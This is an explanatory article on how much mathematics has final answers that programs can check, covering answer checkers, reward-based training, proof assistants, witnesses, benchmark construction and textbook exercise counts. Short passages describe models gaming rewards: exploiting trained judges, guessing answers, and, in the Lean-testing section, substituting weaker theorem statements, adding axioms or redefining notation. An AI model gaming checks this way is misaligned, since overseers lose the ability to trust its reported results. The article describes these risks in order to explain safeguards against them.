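# How much of mathematics has a final answer that a machine can check

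## Final answers, automatic checkers and how a share is counted

AI developers teach large language models (programs that produce text, including mathematics) much of their mathematics by setting them problems and having a second program mark the results. The second program compares the number or formula at the end of the model's solution with a stored answer, without checking the reasoning. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, calls this the dominant recipe for mathematical reasoning in the later stages of training. But mathematicians mostly publish proofs, which don't end in an answer that such a program could check. How much of mathematics the program can mark depends on what counts as an answer and what counts as mathematics. Whether a small share would mean that models trained this way can do little for a working mathematician depends on the same definitions.

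### One equation, two questions

*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) contains about 250,000 problems collected for training language models. One sample problem, paraphrased, is to find the sum of the reciprocals of the largest and smallest values of x² + y², where x and y are real numbers satisfying 4x² − 5xy + 4y² = 5. The recorded answer is 8/5.

The same equation can also be used to ask for a proof that s never exceeds 10/3. Subtracting (3/2)s from both sides gives 5 − (3/2)s = (5/2)(x − y)². A square is never negative, so (3/2)s is at most 5, and s is at most 10/3.

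A program that stores the answer 8/5 can mark the first question immediately. It can't mark the second by comparing final answers, because the question already states the conclusion. A sound proof and a worthless one both end with "hence s ≤ 10/3", and they differ only in the reasoning before that line.

A solver can get full marks on the first question without justifying the answer. They might guess that the extremes occur at x = y and x = −y, compute s = 10/3 and s = 10/13, and add the reciprocals to get 3/10 + 13/10 = 8/5. The guess is right, but the solver has given no reason why s cannot go higher or lower, and the program awards full marks anyway. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) identify two basic limits of rewarding final answers. A model can reach the correct result through bad logic or luck, and the method does not apply to theorem proving at all.

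A *final answer* is a single number, formula or other object that settles a question and that a program can compare with a stored reference. The exact definition varies slightly between problem sets. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US high-school contest, every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. On MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, research questions may have a number, a formula or a specific mathematical object as the answer, as long as it is unique and unambiguous (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Albalak and colleagues require a scalar or a formula and explicitly exclude proofs. They also removed multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions. These have final answers, since a program can compare "yes" with "yes", but they can be poor training material because a guesser gets them right a quarter to half of the time, and rewarding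 guesses teaches a model little.

### How an answer checker works

An *answer checker* is a program that decides whether a submitted final answer equals the reference answer. It first has to find the submitted answer, so developers usually tell the model where to put it. For example, the prompt in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) only adds a request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, using a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language widely used for mathematics.

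*Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training methods, documents the rest of a typical procedure:

1. **Extraction.** The checker takes the last box in the text. If there is none, it looks for a phrase of the form "the final answer is X". It does not fall back on the last number in the text, because a stray digit in the reasoning could match the reference by chance.
2. **Normalization.** It strips units, currency signs and digit separators from both answers and puts fractions and roots into a standard form. If the two now match, it accepts.
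3. **Numerical comparison.** If both answers are real numbers, it accepts a difference of up to 10⁻⁶. This is how 1.6 passes for 8/5.
4. **Symbolic comparison.** Otherwise an algebra program subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. (x + 1)² minus x² + 2x + 1 comes to zero, so those two count as the same answer. The checker gives up after five seconds, since some expressions send the simplifier into very long computations.

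The checker in *CWM* (2025) builds a set of equivalent forms for each of the two answers it compares and accepts if the sets overlap. It does the same for structured objects such as matrices and intervals.

Checkers of this kind rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on a dataset with unusually varied answer formats. The answers they accepted were correct 98 to 100% of the time, but they accepted only 35 to 58% of the correct answers. To isolate the cause, Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran four checkers on them. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one widely used checker, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. It would accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it. Another checker allowed a relative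 error of one in ten thousand, so it wrongly accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000.

Xin's rewritten answers are artificial, so those rates don't measure how often a real model loses a mark it deserved. Most of the faults also look fixable. MathArena asks a model to restate a badly formatted answer and has a language model judge each answer as a second opinion. The two verdicts differ on fewer than 1% of answers, and people review those by hand. So for numbers and ordinary formulas, the checkable share is limited mostly by the mathematics, not the software. Checkers are less reliable on more unusual answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a popular public checker, can still misjudge problems with several answers.

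### From verdict to reward

*Answer training* is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model receives a reward when its final answer matches the reference. It is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that also covers tasks outside mathematics. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the checker scores each one 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

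*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the algorithm, introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that scores each attempt relative to its group. If a model makes eight attempts and two are right, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and the other six are 0.25 below it. The algorithm rescales these differences by the spread of the group, then pushes the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Albalak and colleagues expect this difficulty for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two of their sources of competition problems, Omni-MATH and HARP, because the model could solve almost none of those problems.

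*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used little more than this. The reward for an early version of the model was the checker's verdict plus an equally weighted term for following the required format. The developers left trained judges out of the reward for reasoning tasks because a model under heavy training tends to find responses that such a judge scores highly but that aren't correct. A fixed rule about equality is much harder to exploit, which is a large part of the appeal of final answers. But no part of this process checks the argument, so the solver who guessed x = y earns the same reward of 1 as the solver who proved the bound.

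### Two ways to check an argument

A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, which is like a programming language with exact rules of inference. Lean and Isabelle are two of the best known. Somebody first has to translate the statement and its proof from ordinary mathematical prose into the formal language, a step called *formalization*. For the bound s ≤ 10/3 this takes a few lines: the equation as hypothesis, the inequality as claim, and the identity with the square. The software accepts any valid proof and doesn't need a reference proof for comparison. Proofs written by language models require some precautions. MathArena's Lean test puts the original theorem statement back into each submission, so that a model cannot substitute a weaker one. It also rejects proofs that bring in extra axioms, and it runs a tool that detects whether the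 model has redefined familiar notation. These checks don't establish that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant, and translation can take a lot of work.

A *proof grader* is a person, such as an examiner or journal referee, or a language model that reads a proof in prose and scores it. Shao and colleagues trained a model to give 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw or a critical gap. A solver who only tried x = y and x = −y should not get a 1. To grade the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena's team gave three language models a scoring guide for each problem and took the lowest of their scores, since model graders tend to be generous. The team then reviewed every solution. The guides mattered more than the team had expected, because small choices of phrasing misled the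 graders. Proof grading also needs no stored answer, but the score is a judgement about prose, and two competent graders can differ.

### What mathematicians produce

Proofs are only part of what mathematicians make. The prime numbers supply an instance of each main product:

- **Computations.** There are 78,498 primes below one million.
- **Examples and counterexamples.** 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89, which refutes the guess that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime whenever p is.
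- **Theorems with proofs.** There are infinitely many primes.
- **Definitions.** A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself. (The exclusion of 1 is a choice, and a good one: without it, factorization into primes would not be unique.)
- **Conjectures.** There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Nobody has published an accepted proof.
- **Expositions.** A textbook chapter or lecture that makes the above intelligible to somebody new to it.

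The first item clearly has a final answer, and a program can confirm the second by multiplication. The later items are harder to check. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, adds activities that leave even less of a trace in print: searching the literature, formulating intermediate conjectures, noticing an analogy with another theorem, and looking for definitions that make a theory clear. Frieder and colleagues complained that most datasets for language models concentrate on questions with a unique and typically numerical answer, because those are easy to mark. The tests have broadened a good deal since the paper appeared in December 2024. MathArena now covers written proofs, Lean proofs and the detection of false claims, but its maintainers still list conjecturing and the clear communication of ideas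 among the things it does not measure.

### A share of what?

The *checkable share* is the fraction of some stated body of mathematics that has a final answer an answer checker can judge. The body matters enormously. When Albalak and colleagues filtered out problems that ask for a proof, their filter flagged 30,357 in an olympiad collection that had started with 150,563 problems. In a collection of school word problems of about the same size it flagged 5. (The olympiad figure is probably too low, since an earlier step had already dropped problems whose solution did not contain exactly one boxed answer.)

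Even for a fixed body of mathematics, the share depends on the *unit of count*, which could be exercises, theorems, papers or hours of work. In an invented example, a paper contains 4 definitions, 12 lemmas (results used to prove a larger one), 3 theorems and 1 explicit formula, which gives the number of objects of some kind as a function of n. The formula is a final answer, and none of the other 19 items has one. The author spent 400 hours on the paper: 150 on false starts and getting the definitions right, 200 on the proofs, 10 on working out the formula and 40 on writing.

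| Unit of count | Total | With a final answer | Checkable share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Headline results (theorems and formula) | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Papers with at least one final answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Hours of work | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

Each row depends on a further choice about what to count. Leaving out definitions, on the grounds that they don't assert anything, means dividing by 16, which gives about 6%. If the formula is a remark in the last section and the abstract announces only the theorems, the headline share drops from 25% to zero. A stricter rule for papers, under which every headline result must have a final answer, also takes the third row from 100% to zero. The share of hours is the hardest to settle. If the formula rests on five of the lemmas, and those took 80 hours to prove, counting that time toward the formula makes its share 90 hours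 out of 400, or 22.5%. The checker would still check only the formula, not the lemmas.

The right unit depends on the purpose. Somebody looking for training problems should count statements or headline results, since each suitable one yields a question. MathArena, for instance, draws its final-answer research questions from the abstracts of new papers so that they reflect central results. Somebody asking how much of a mathematician's job resembles these questions should count hours. Hours are also the hardest unit to get data on, because published papers don't record how long each part took or how much work went into discarded ideas.

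## Which mathematical statements have a checkable answer

Whatever the unit of count, someone has to decide which items have a final answer. That usually depends on a statement's form and rarely on its subject. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) needed a written rule for *RealMath* because they had a language model pick theorems out of research papers and turn them into questions. Their instructions list the forms to accept and the forms to refuse, and the paper shows two accepted theorems and two refused ones.

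A checker that compares answers with a single stored reference only works if the correct answer is unique. The answer should also be hard to guess, and finding it should take much of the work that went into the theorem. Few forms of statement meet all three criteria well. The table gives the usual verdict for each form, though most have exceptions.

| Form of statement | Unique answer? | Easy to guess? | Does finding the answer take most of the work? |
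| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact value or formula | Yes | Seldom blindly, often from small cases | Often, apart from the proof |
| "If and only if" with a short solution set | Yes, as a set | Sometimes | Partly |
| Yes/no question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bound or growth rate | Only if it is the best possible | Often | Seldom |
| Existence | No, usually many objects will do | Seldom | Often, if the object is explicit |
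| Universal claim | Nothing to answer except "true" | Yes | No, unless the claim is false |
| Classification | Yes, if the list is short and has standard names | Sometimes | Seldom |

### Values and conditions

The first theorem that Zhang and colleagues accept is about Peisert graphs. These are networks built from a finite number system with q elements, where q is an even power of a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The theorem gives the number of triangles in the graph. The question asks for that number as a function of q, and the stored answer is q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. For q = 9 the formula correctly gives 6. The graph is then a 3 × 3 board with squares joined if they share a row or column, and its triangles are the three rows and three columns.

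A solver is very unlikely to guess the 48. But one who assumes that the count is a cubic polynomial in q could find the formula without proving it, by having a computer count the triangles for q = 9, 49, 81 and 121 and solving for the four coefficients. There is also a short proof. The graph has q(q − 1)/4 edges, and by a standard result each edge lies in (q − 5)/4 triangles. Multiplying these two numbers counts each triangle three times, once per edge, so dividing the product by 3 gives the formula.

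The second accepted theorem concerns a symmetry that depends on a nonzero complex number α. The symmetry lifts to a geometric space called a Π-symmetric super-Grassmannian if and only if α = ±i, and the question asks for these values of α. The set of values is unique, but it is much easier to guess than the triangle formula because ±1 and ±i are among the first numbers anybody would try. A solver can submit ±i without proving either that the symmetry lifts for these two values or that it lifts for no others.

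An "if and only if" statement with no number on either side does not have a checkable answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example that a graph is bipartite if and only if it has no cycle of odd length. A solver asked for a condition equivalent to being bipartite could reply that the vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no neighbours share a colour, which is correct but only restates the definition.

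Some of their rules are stricter than uniqueness requires. They exclude any theorem that a property holds if and only if n ≥ 5, although "What is the least n for which it holds?" has the single answer 5. Other rules allow questions with hardly any content. If a theorem states that an equation has a unique solution without giving it, the model may write a question about the number of solutions, and the answer is 1. If the theorem is an identity between two complicated sums, the model is supposed to write a question about their difference, and the answer is 0. One of their examples starts from a theorem that X is Pareto optimal (nobody can gain without somebody else losing) if and only if Φ(X) = 0. The question becomes "If X is Pareto optimal, what is Φ(X)?", which again has the answer 0 and covers only one direction of the theorem. A later step uses a model to remove questions with easily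 guessed answers, which presumably catches some of these.

### Yes/no questions and bounds

Putting "Is it true that" in front of any theorem turns it into a yes/no question. If such questions counted, the checkable share of theorems would be a meaningless 100%. Zhang and colleagues give the example of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that a computer cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions it can quickly check. If someone proved it, the interesting part would be the proof, since stating the conclusion takes no skill.

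The answer to a question that asks for an exact value can still be guessed when there are few candidates. The famous and still unsolved Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms of mathematics leave it undecided, so a guesser has one chance in three of being right. In Adamczewski and Bloom's collection, a model has to prove or disprove each statement in the proof assistant Lean, so they replaced the question with three statements, one for each candidate.

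The two theorems that Zhang and colleagues reject both contain an inequality. The first says that a certain constant Γ is less than 1/2 for every uniformly convex Banach space (a kind of space with a notion of length whose unit ball is evenly rounded). Asked for a bound on Γ, a solver might answer that Γ is less than 1, which is true but weaker. Another might answer that Γ is less than 0.4, which would be a stronger theorem if it were true, but a checker that stores only 1/2 cannot determine whether it is. Statements in big-O notation, which bound how fast something grows, fail for the same reason, because anything that grows at most like n² also grows at most like n³.

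The second theorem that Zhang and colleagues exclude is a reverse isoperimetric inequality. In the plane, a linear transformation (stretching, shearing or rotating) can turn any convex shape into one whose perimeter squared, divided by its area, is at most 12√3 (about 20.8), the value for an equilateral triangle. They exclude the theorem because it establishes that a suitable transformation exists without constructing it, so there is no fixed answer to ask for.

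The theorem can still be turned into a question with a checkable answer, because its constant is the best possible. Among triangles of a given area, the equilateral one has the smallest perimeter, so no transformation brings a triangle's ratio below 12√3. The question "What is the smallest constant that works for every convex shape?" therefore has a unique answer. The same approach works in higher dimensions, where a formula in n replaces 12√3. But anyone who suspects that the triangle is the worst shape can work out its ratio in a minute, so the question doesn't test the hard part of the theorem, which is proving that no other convex shape is worse.

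### Universal claims and classifications

A universal claim is a statement that everything of some kind has some property. If it is true, the statement already contains its conclusion, such as the bound s ≤ 10/3 for the sum of squares, so there is no separate answer to check. If it is false, a single counterexample refutes it, and a program may be able to check the counterexample.

A classification lists every object of some kind. There are five regular polyhedra, and a checker could easily compare a submitted list of their names with a stored one. A longer classification loses much more of its content when it is turned into a question with a checkable answer. The finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, fall into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The question "How many sporadic groups are there?" has the answer 26, which a solver can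 recall without knowing any of the proof, which fills many thousands of journal pages.

Answers can also be hard to check when one structure has many correct descriptions. Zhang and colleagues exclude theorems saying that one structure is isomorphic to another (the same up to relabelling) for this reason. For example, counting round a six-hour clock has the same structure as counting round a two-hour and a three-hour clock together. For finite commutative groups like this one, a checker could convert both descriptions to a standard form. But for groups described by generators and relations, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two descriptions give the same group.

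### Witnesses

A *witness* for an existence statement is a constructed object, such as a graph or a counterexample, whose required property a program can test directly. Comparing a submission with one stored object instead would reject most right answers, because an existence statement usually has many. The program needs no reference answer, so it also works on unsolved problems.

The last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has a final answer and a witness. Somebody lays non-overlapping rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest possible number of tiles? The answer is 2112. For an n × n grid with n a perfect square, it is n + 2√n − 3, so a 4 × 4 grid needs five tiles. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six, and this arrangement takes five (each letter is a tile, each dot an uncovered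 square):

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

A program can instantly confirm that the letters form rectangles and that each row and column has one dot. This establishes that five tiles are enough, but ruling out four requires a separate proof.

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2026) tested language models on 50 olympiad problems of this kind, asking for both a written proof and a witness in a fixed format. When a proof got a high score but the witness failed its test, the proof often had a hidden gap, such as asserting that an object exists without constructing it. Kimi-K2.6 scored well below GPT-5.5 on problems that call mainly for proof, but above it on the construction problems when each model's best of four attempts counted.

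The Jacobian conjecture supplied a much more famous witness in July 2026. It concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it scales volume near a point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then some polynomial map reverses the original. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, posted a map in three dimensions that he said he had found with the language model Claude Fable 5. As *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it, the point (x, y, z) goes to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

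- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm by multiplying out. The rest of the check takes a few lines by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because the map can be extended by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged.

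Others had verified the explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Referees would have taken far longer to check a refutation that relied on a long abstract argument.

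The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that an earlier proof covers two-dimensional maps of degree up to 100, so any counterexample must have a higher degree. If none exists, searching will never settle the question.

This one-sidedness affects the research institute Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. According to the collection's guide, *About FrontierMath*, very likely at least 10% of the problems, and probably under 40%, have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI left out problems that ask for an object mathematicians agree doesn't exist, such as a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis.

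Epoch AI's announcement of *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes several kinds of checkable answer. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the sporadic group M₂₃ as their group of symmetries. No known technique can find such a polynomial, but a proposed one can be checked quickly. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number n, and no program can check every case. For these, the solver submits an algorithm, and the checker runs it on a set of large values of n for which no construction is known. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

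The checking programs are slow to write and can be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs would not have recognized correct solutions reliably enough. They also judge that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which such programs can't check. They give no count, and they made this judgment while introducing a rival collection based on Lean. Still, Epoch AI acknowledges in its guide that requiring an answer a program can check excludes very many important questions.

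### Two theorems with the same quantifiers

If existence statements can have witnesses, it would be convenient to find them by looking at the logic of a theorem. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, explains why this doesn't work. He compares two theorems that have almost the same structure when written out in full:

- **Vinogradov.** There is a number N such that, for every odd n ≥ N, there are primes p₁, p₂ and p₃ with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n.
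- **Gluskin.** There is a number c > 0 such that, for every n, there are n-dimensional normed spaces X and Y whose distance d(X, Y) is at least cn.

Vinogradov's and Gluskin's results both have the form "there is", then "for every", then "there are". Yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's result a theorem about all large odd numbers and regard Gluskin's as an example. (Gowers leaves out the word "odd" in Vinogradov's result, which makes no difference to his argument.)

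A normed space is a space with a way of measuring length, which is determined by its unit ball, the set of points at distance at most 1 from the origin. The Banach–Mazur distance between two such spaces is the smallest factor by which a linear map from one to the other must distort lengths. In the plane, a space whose unit ball is a square and one whose unit ball is a diamond are at distance 1, because a rotation and a rescaling turn one into the other. A theorem of Fritz John implies that the distance between two n-dimensional spaces is at most n. Gluskin showed in 1981 that the maximum distance grows in proportion to n, although the best-known spaces are all within about √n of each other, which had suggested that the maximum might be much smaller. He proved that two spaces whose unit balls have randomly chosen corners are very likely to be far apart.

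Gowers distinguishes the two theorems by the role of n. In Vinogradov's theorem, the whole challenge is to find three primes that add up to the given n, while in Gluskin's, spaces of dimension n are easy to find and the challenge is to make them far apart. Gluskin's theorem is more naturally read as a recipe that produces a pair of spaces for each dimension. Logicians call this step Skolemization. It replaces "for every n there is a suitable object" with "there is a function that gives a suitable object for each n". Epoch AI does the same when it asks for an algorithm instead of a proof about every n.

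A theorem can read as an example and still give a program very little to check. Gluskin's argument doesn't single out any pair of spaces. Even if somebody drew a pair at random, a program would have to show that every linear map between them distorts lengths badly, which is itself a universal claim. Each instance of Vinogradov's theorem, by contrast, has a witness that is easy to check, such as 2025 = 3 + 5 + 2017, though checking instances, however many, doesn't prove the theorem.

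Conversely, Gowers points out that some universal claims follow from the existence of one object. One example is the claim that no weighted average of the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equals (2, 1), which covers infinitely many averages. The sum of the coordinates is at most 2 at each of the four points, so it is at most 2 at every average, but it is 3 at (2, 1). The function that adds the coordinates is therefore a witness, and a program can test it with five additions. His other example is the theorem that a torus (the surface of a ring) can't be continuously deformed into a sphere. The usual proof finds a quantity that such deformations preserve and that differs between the two surfaces.

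### Rewriting a theorem as a question

*Rewriting* means turning a theorem into a question with a final answer. One way is to ask for the best constant in an inequality. Another is to apply a theorem to a particular case and ask for the resulting number. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the best-known collection built this way. More than 60 mathematicians wrote hundreds of new problems whose answers are exact integers or objects such as matrices and symbolic expressions. Reviewers checked that each problem was "guessproof", meaning that someone who hadn't done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. A model being tested may run programs while it works, and it submits a short piece of code that returns the answer.

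A problem writer who asks for the number of triangles in a Peisert graph has to choose q carefully. For q = 7⁴ = 2401, the answer is 287,639,800, which nobody would guess. But a computer can build a graph with 2401 vertices and count its triangles directly, so this version tests only programming. For q = 7¹², the graph has about 14 billion vertices, too many for direct counting, so the solver needs the Peisert formula. Even then, they can find the formula by fitting a polynomial to small cases, without proving anything.

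Reaching an answer by unproved reasoning can be a more serious problem than reaching it by computation. One of the published *FrontierMath* samples deals with Artin's conjecture on primitive roots, and a simpler, invented question about the same conjecture shows the problem. The number 2 is a primitive root of a prime p if its powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by p. It is a primitive root of 5, where the remainders are 2, 4, 3 and 1, but not of 7, where they are only 2, 4 and 1. The invented question is what proportion of primes have 2 as a primitive root, to six decimal places.

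Counting the primes below one million gives only two or three reliable digits of the proportion of primes that have 2 as a primitive root. If the errors behave like those of random sampling, six decimal places would take something like a trillion primes. A heuristic is much faster. The number 2 fails to be a primitive root of p exactly when some prime r divides p − 1 and 2 is an r-th power modulo p. The first condition holds for one prime p in r − 1, and the second should then hold about one time in r, so r should rule out a fraction 1/(r(r − 1)) of the primes p. Treating different values of r as independent gives the product (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/20)(1 − 1/42)⋯, which tends to 0.373956. Nobody has proved that this is the true proportion without assuming a form of the Riemann hypothesis. A solver who multiplies the factors without considering the independence assumption would still get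 full marks.

Mathematicians also use heuristic reasoning, and it is valuable. Gowers says he understands pretty well why Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) is true, since a plausible random model of the primes implies it and agrees with the data. He adds that this understanding would be of limited help in seriously attempting a proof, because the main task would be to find techniques strong enough to make the heuristic rigorous. A question that requires only a final answer does not test the ability to do this.

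Numerical agreement has a similar weakness. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a collection of mostly unsolved problems. In some of them, a model proposes an exact formula for a constant, and a program compares it with a very precise numerical value. According to the paper, a formula that matches to 20 digits is still only a strong conjecture. The number e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to more than 20 digits, but the two are not equal.

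Rewriting can also change the mathematics by accident. *RealMath* introduces its method with the theorem that, for even n, the number of "shallow, 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations" of length n is n²/4 + 1. These are orderings of the numbers 1 to n that satisfy three technical conditions. The question printed in the paper leaves out "shallow". For n = 4, six permutations meet the other two conditions: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. The formula gives five, because 3412 isn't shallow, so a solver who correctly answers the question as printed would disagree with the stored answer. The example is only an illustration in the introduction, and models also see the text of the source paper before the theorem, which might lead them to the intended answer.

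### Errors in the stored answers

*FrontierMath* had many errors, despite its expert authors and reviewers. At the launch in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The hardest tier had a similar error rate to the rest, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed.

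The changelog doesn't separate wrong stored answers from faulty or ambiguous questions, so 42% is not the rate at which the checker would have failed a correct solver, but it is still about eight times the early estimate. The software compared answers as intended, and the faults were in the questions and answers people had supplied. The answer to a rewritten problem comes from a long derivation that its author may never have published and that perhaps only one or two reviewers have gone through. If the author makes a mistake in the derivation, the stored integer doesn't show where.

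## Exercises in textbooks

Exercises are easier to classify than theorems because their wording usually makes clear what the student should hand in. A student given "Differentiate x² sin x" hands in a formula, while one given "Show that every differentiable function is continuous" hands in a proof. Roughly nine in ten exercises in school algebra and first-year calculus have a final answer. In abstract algebra, the study of structures such as groups and rings, the proportion is probably closer to one in ten.

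| Level | Estimated checkable share of exercises | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School algebra | 85–95%, less in some textbooks | Several counts of textbook tasks |
| School geometry | 50–80% | Guess |
| First-year calculus | 80–95% | Large count of exam questions |
| First course in linear algebra | 50–80% | Guess |
| Analysis | 25–60% | Small sample of exercises |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 5–25% | Small sample of exercises |
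| Graduate texts in pure mathematics | Under 15% | Mostly a guess |

These ranges are rough because most of the researchers wanted to know how often students have to reason or prove. The remaining exercises are not exactly the ones whose answers a program can mark.

### School algebra and geometry

*Examining Reasoning-and-Proving in the Treatment of Complex Numbers in Irish Secondary Mathematics* (Davis, 2013) covers the complex-number units of six Irish textbooks and a teaching plan from the national curriculum reform. Davis first searched for words such as "prove", "show", "verify", "explain" and "investigate", then read each candidate to decide whether it called for reasoning or proof, a category that also includes spotting patterns and making conjectures. Such tasks made up 9.1% of the 1,274 ordinary-level tasks and 13.3% of the 1,373 higher-level tasks. Without the tasks that only ask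 for patterns or conjectures, the figures are about 8% and 12.5%.

Some tasks that count as proof still have final answers. The teaching plan has students write a general complex number as a + bi, find its conjugate a − bi, and add the two. Davis counts this as a general proof that the sum is always real, but the student's work ends in the formula 2a, which a checker could mark. One of the textbooks asks students only to verify the fact for 13 + 2i, where the sum is 26. There are also tasks that involve no proof but that a checker that compares formulas can't mark, such as finding a point on a diagram. So subtracting the percentage of proof tasks from 100% gives a decent but inexact estimate of the checkable share.

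American textbooks on neighbouring topics have even less proof. *Opportunities to Learn Reasoning and Proof in High School Mathematics Textbooks* (Thompson, Senk and Johnson, 2012) examined the lessons on exponents, logarithms and polynomials in 20 books. According to Davis, 3.1% of the 9,742 tasks in those lessons asked students to develop or evaluate an argument. Including tasks on conjectures, counterexamples and correcting faulty arguments raises the figure to 6%.

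The share of tasks that involve reasoning or proof varies widely between books. Davis cites a US series for ages 12 to 14 in which the share was 40% of 4,855 tasks. The series was "reform-oriented", meaning that it followed a movement to have students investigate and explain more. An earlier count by Davis found 22% in the polynomial unit of one reform-oriented high-school textbook and 4% in a more conventional one. Some of the variation between studies may come from their methods. *What do we know about reasoning and proving?*, a review of this research, found that studies differ greatly in how they define reasoning and proving and in how they analyse the books. But Davis's 22% and 4% come from a single study, so that gap probably reflects a real difference between the books.

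More than 60% of the tasks in the series for younger students could be checkable, even though 40% are reasoning tasks. About a quarter of these reasoning tasks involved finding a pattern or making a conjecture, and many pattern questions have a final answer, such as the next term of a sequence.

The table's 50–80% for school geometry is a guess, because none of these counts settles the figure. Geometry is the course in which American schools have traditionally taught proof. An exercise may ask for the size of an angle or for a proof that two triangles are congruent, and the mix varies a lot from book to book.

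### Calculus and linear algebra

The largest count for university mathematics covers examinations. Tallman, Carlson and colleagues (2016), in *A Characterization of Calculus I Final Exams in U.S. Colleges and Universities*, drew a random sample of 150 exams from 253 that instructors had submitted for the 2010/11 academic year. They coded 3,735 questions, treating each part of a longer question as a separate one. Their coding scheme records what kind of thinking a question requires, how it presents information and in what form the student has to reply, and its format. The format codes are the most useful here:

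- **Multiple choice:** 12.9% of questions.
- **Short answer:** 85.6%. The question has one correct answer, and the student can foresee what form it will take.
- **Broad open-ended:** 1.3%. Students can express the answer in several ways, and its form isn't obvious in advance.

These totals include word problems and questions that also ask for an explanation or justification. Without the explanations and justifications, multiple-choice and short-answer questions still make up 94% of the total.

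The 94% figure probably overestimates the checkable share, because a short answer can be something other than a number or formula. Of all the questions, 5.7% required a graph, 4.4% a definition or theorem, 1.5% a proof and 0.6% an example or counterexample. If none of these overlap and all of them fall within the 94%, removing them leaves 82%. That is too low, since some definition questions are multiple choice and a program can often test an example. The 82% figure also relies on less consistent coding. When three people coded the same ten exams, they agreed on 92.7% of the format codes but only 73.2% of the codes for how questions and answers present information.

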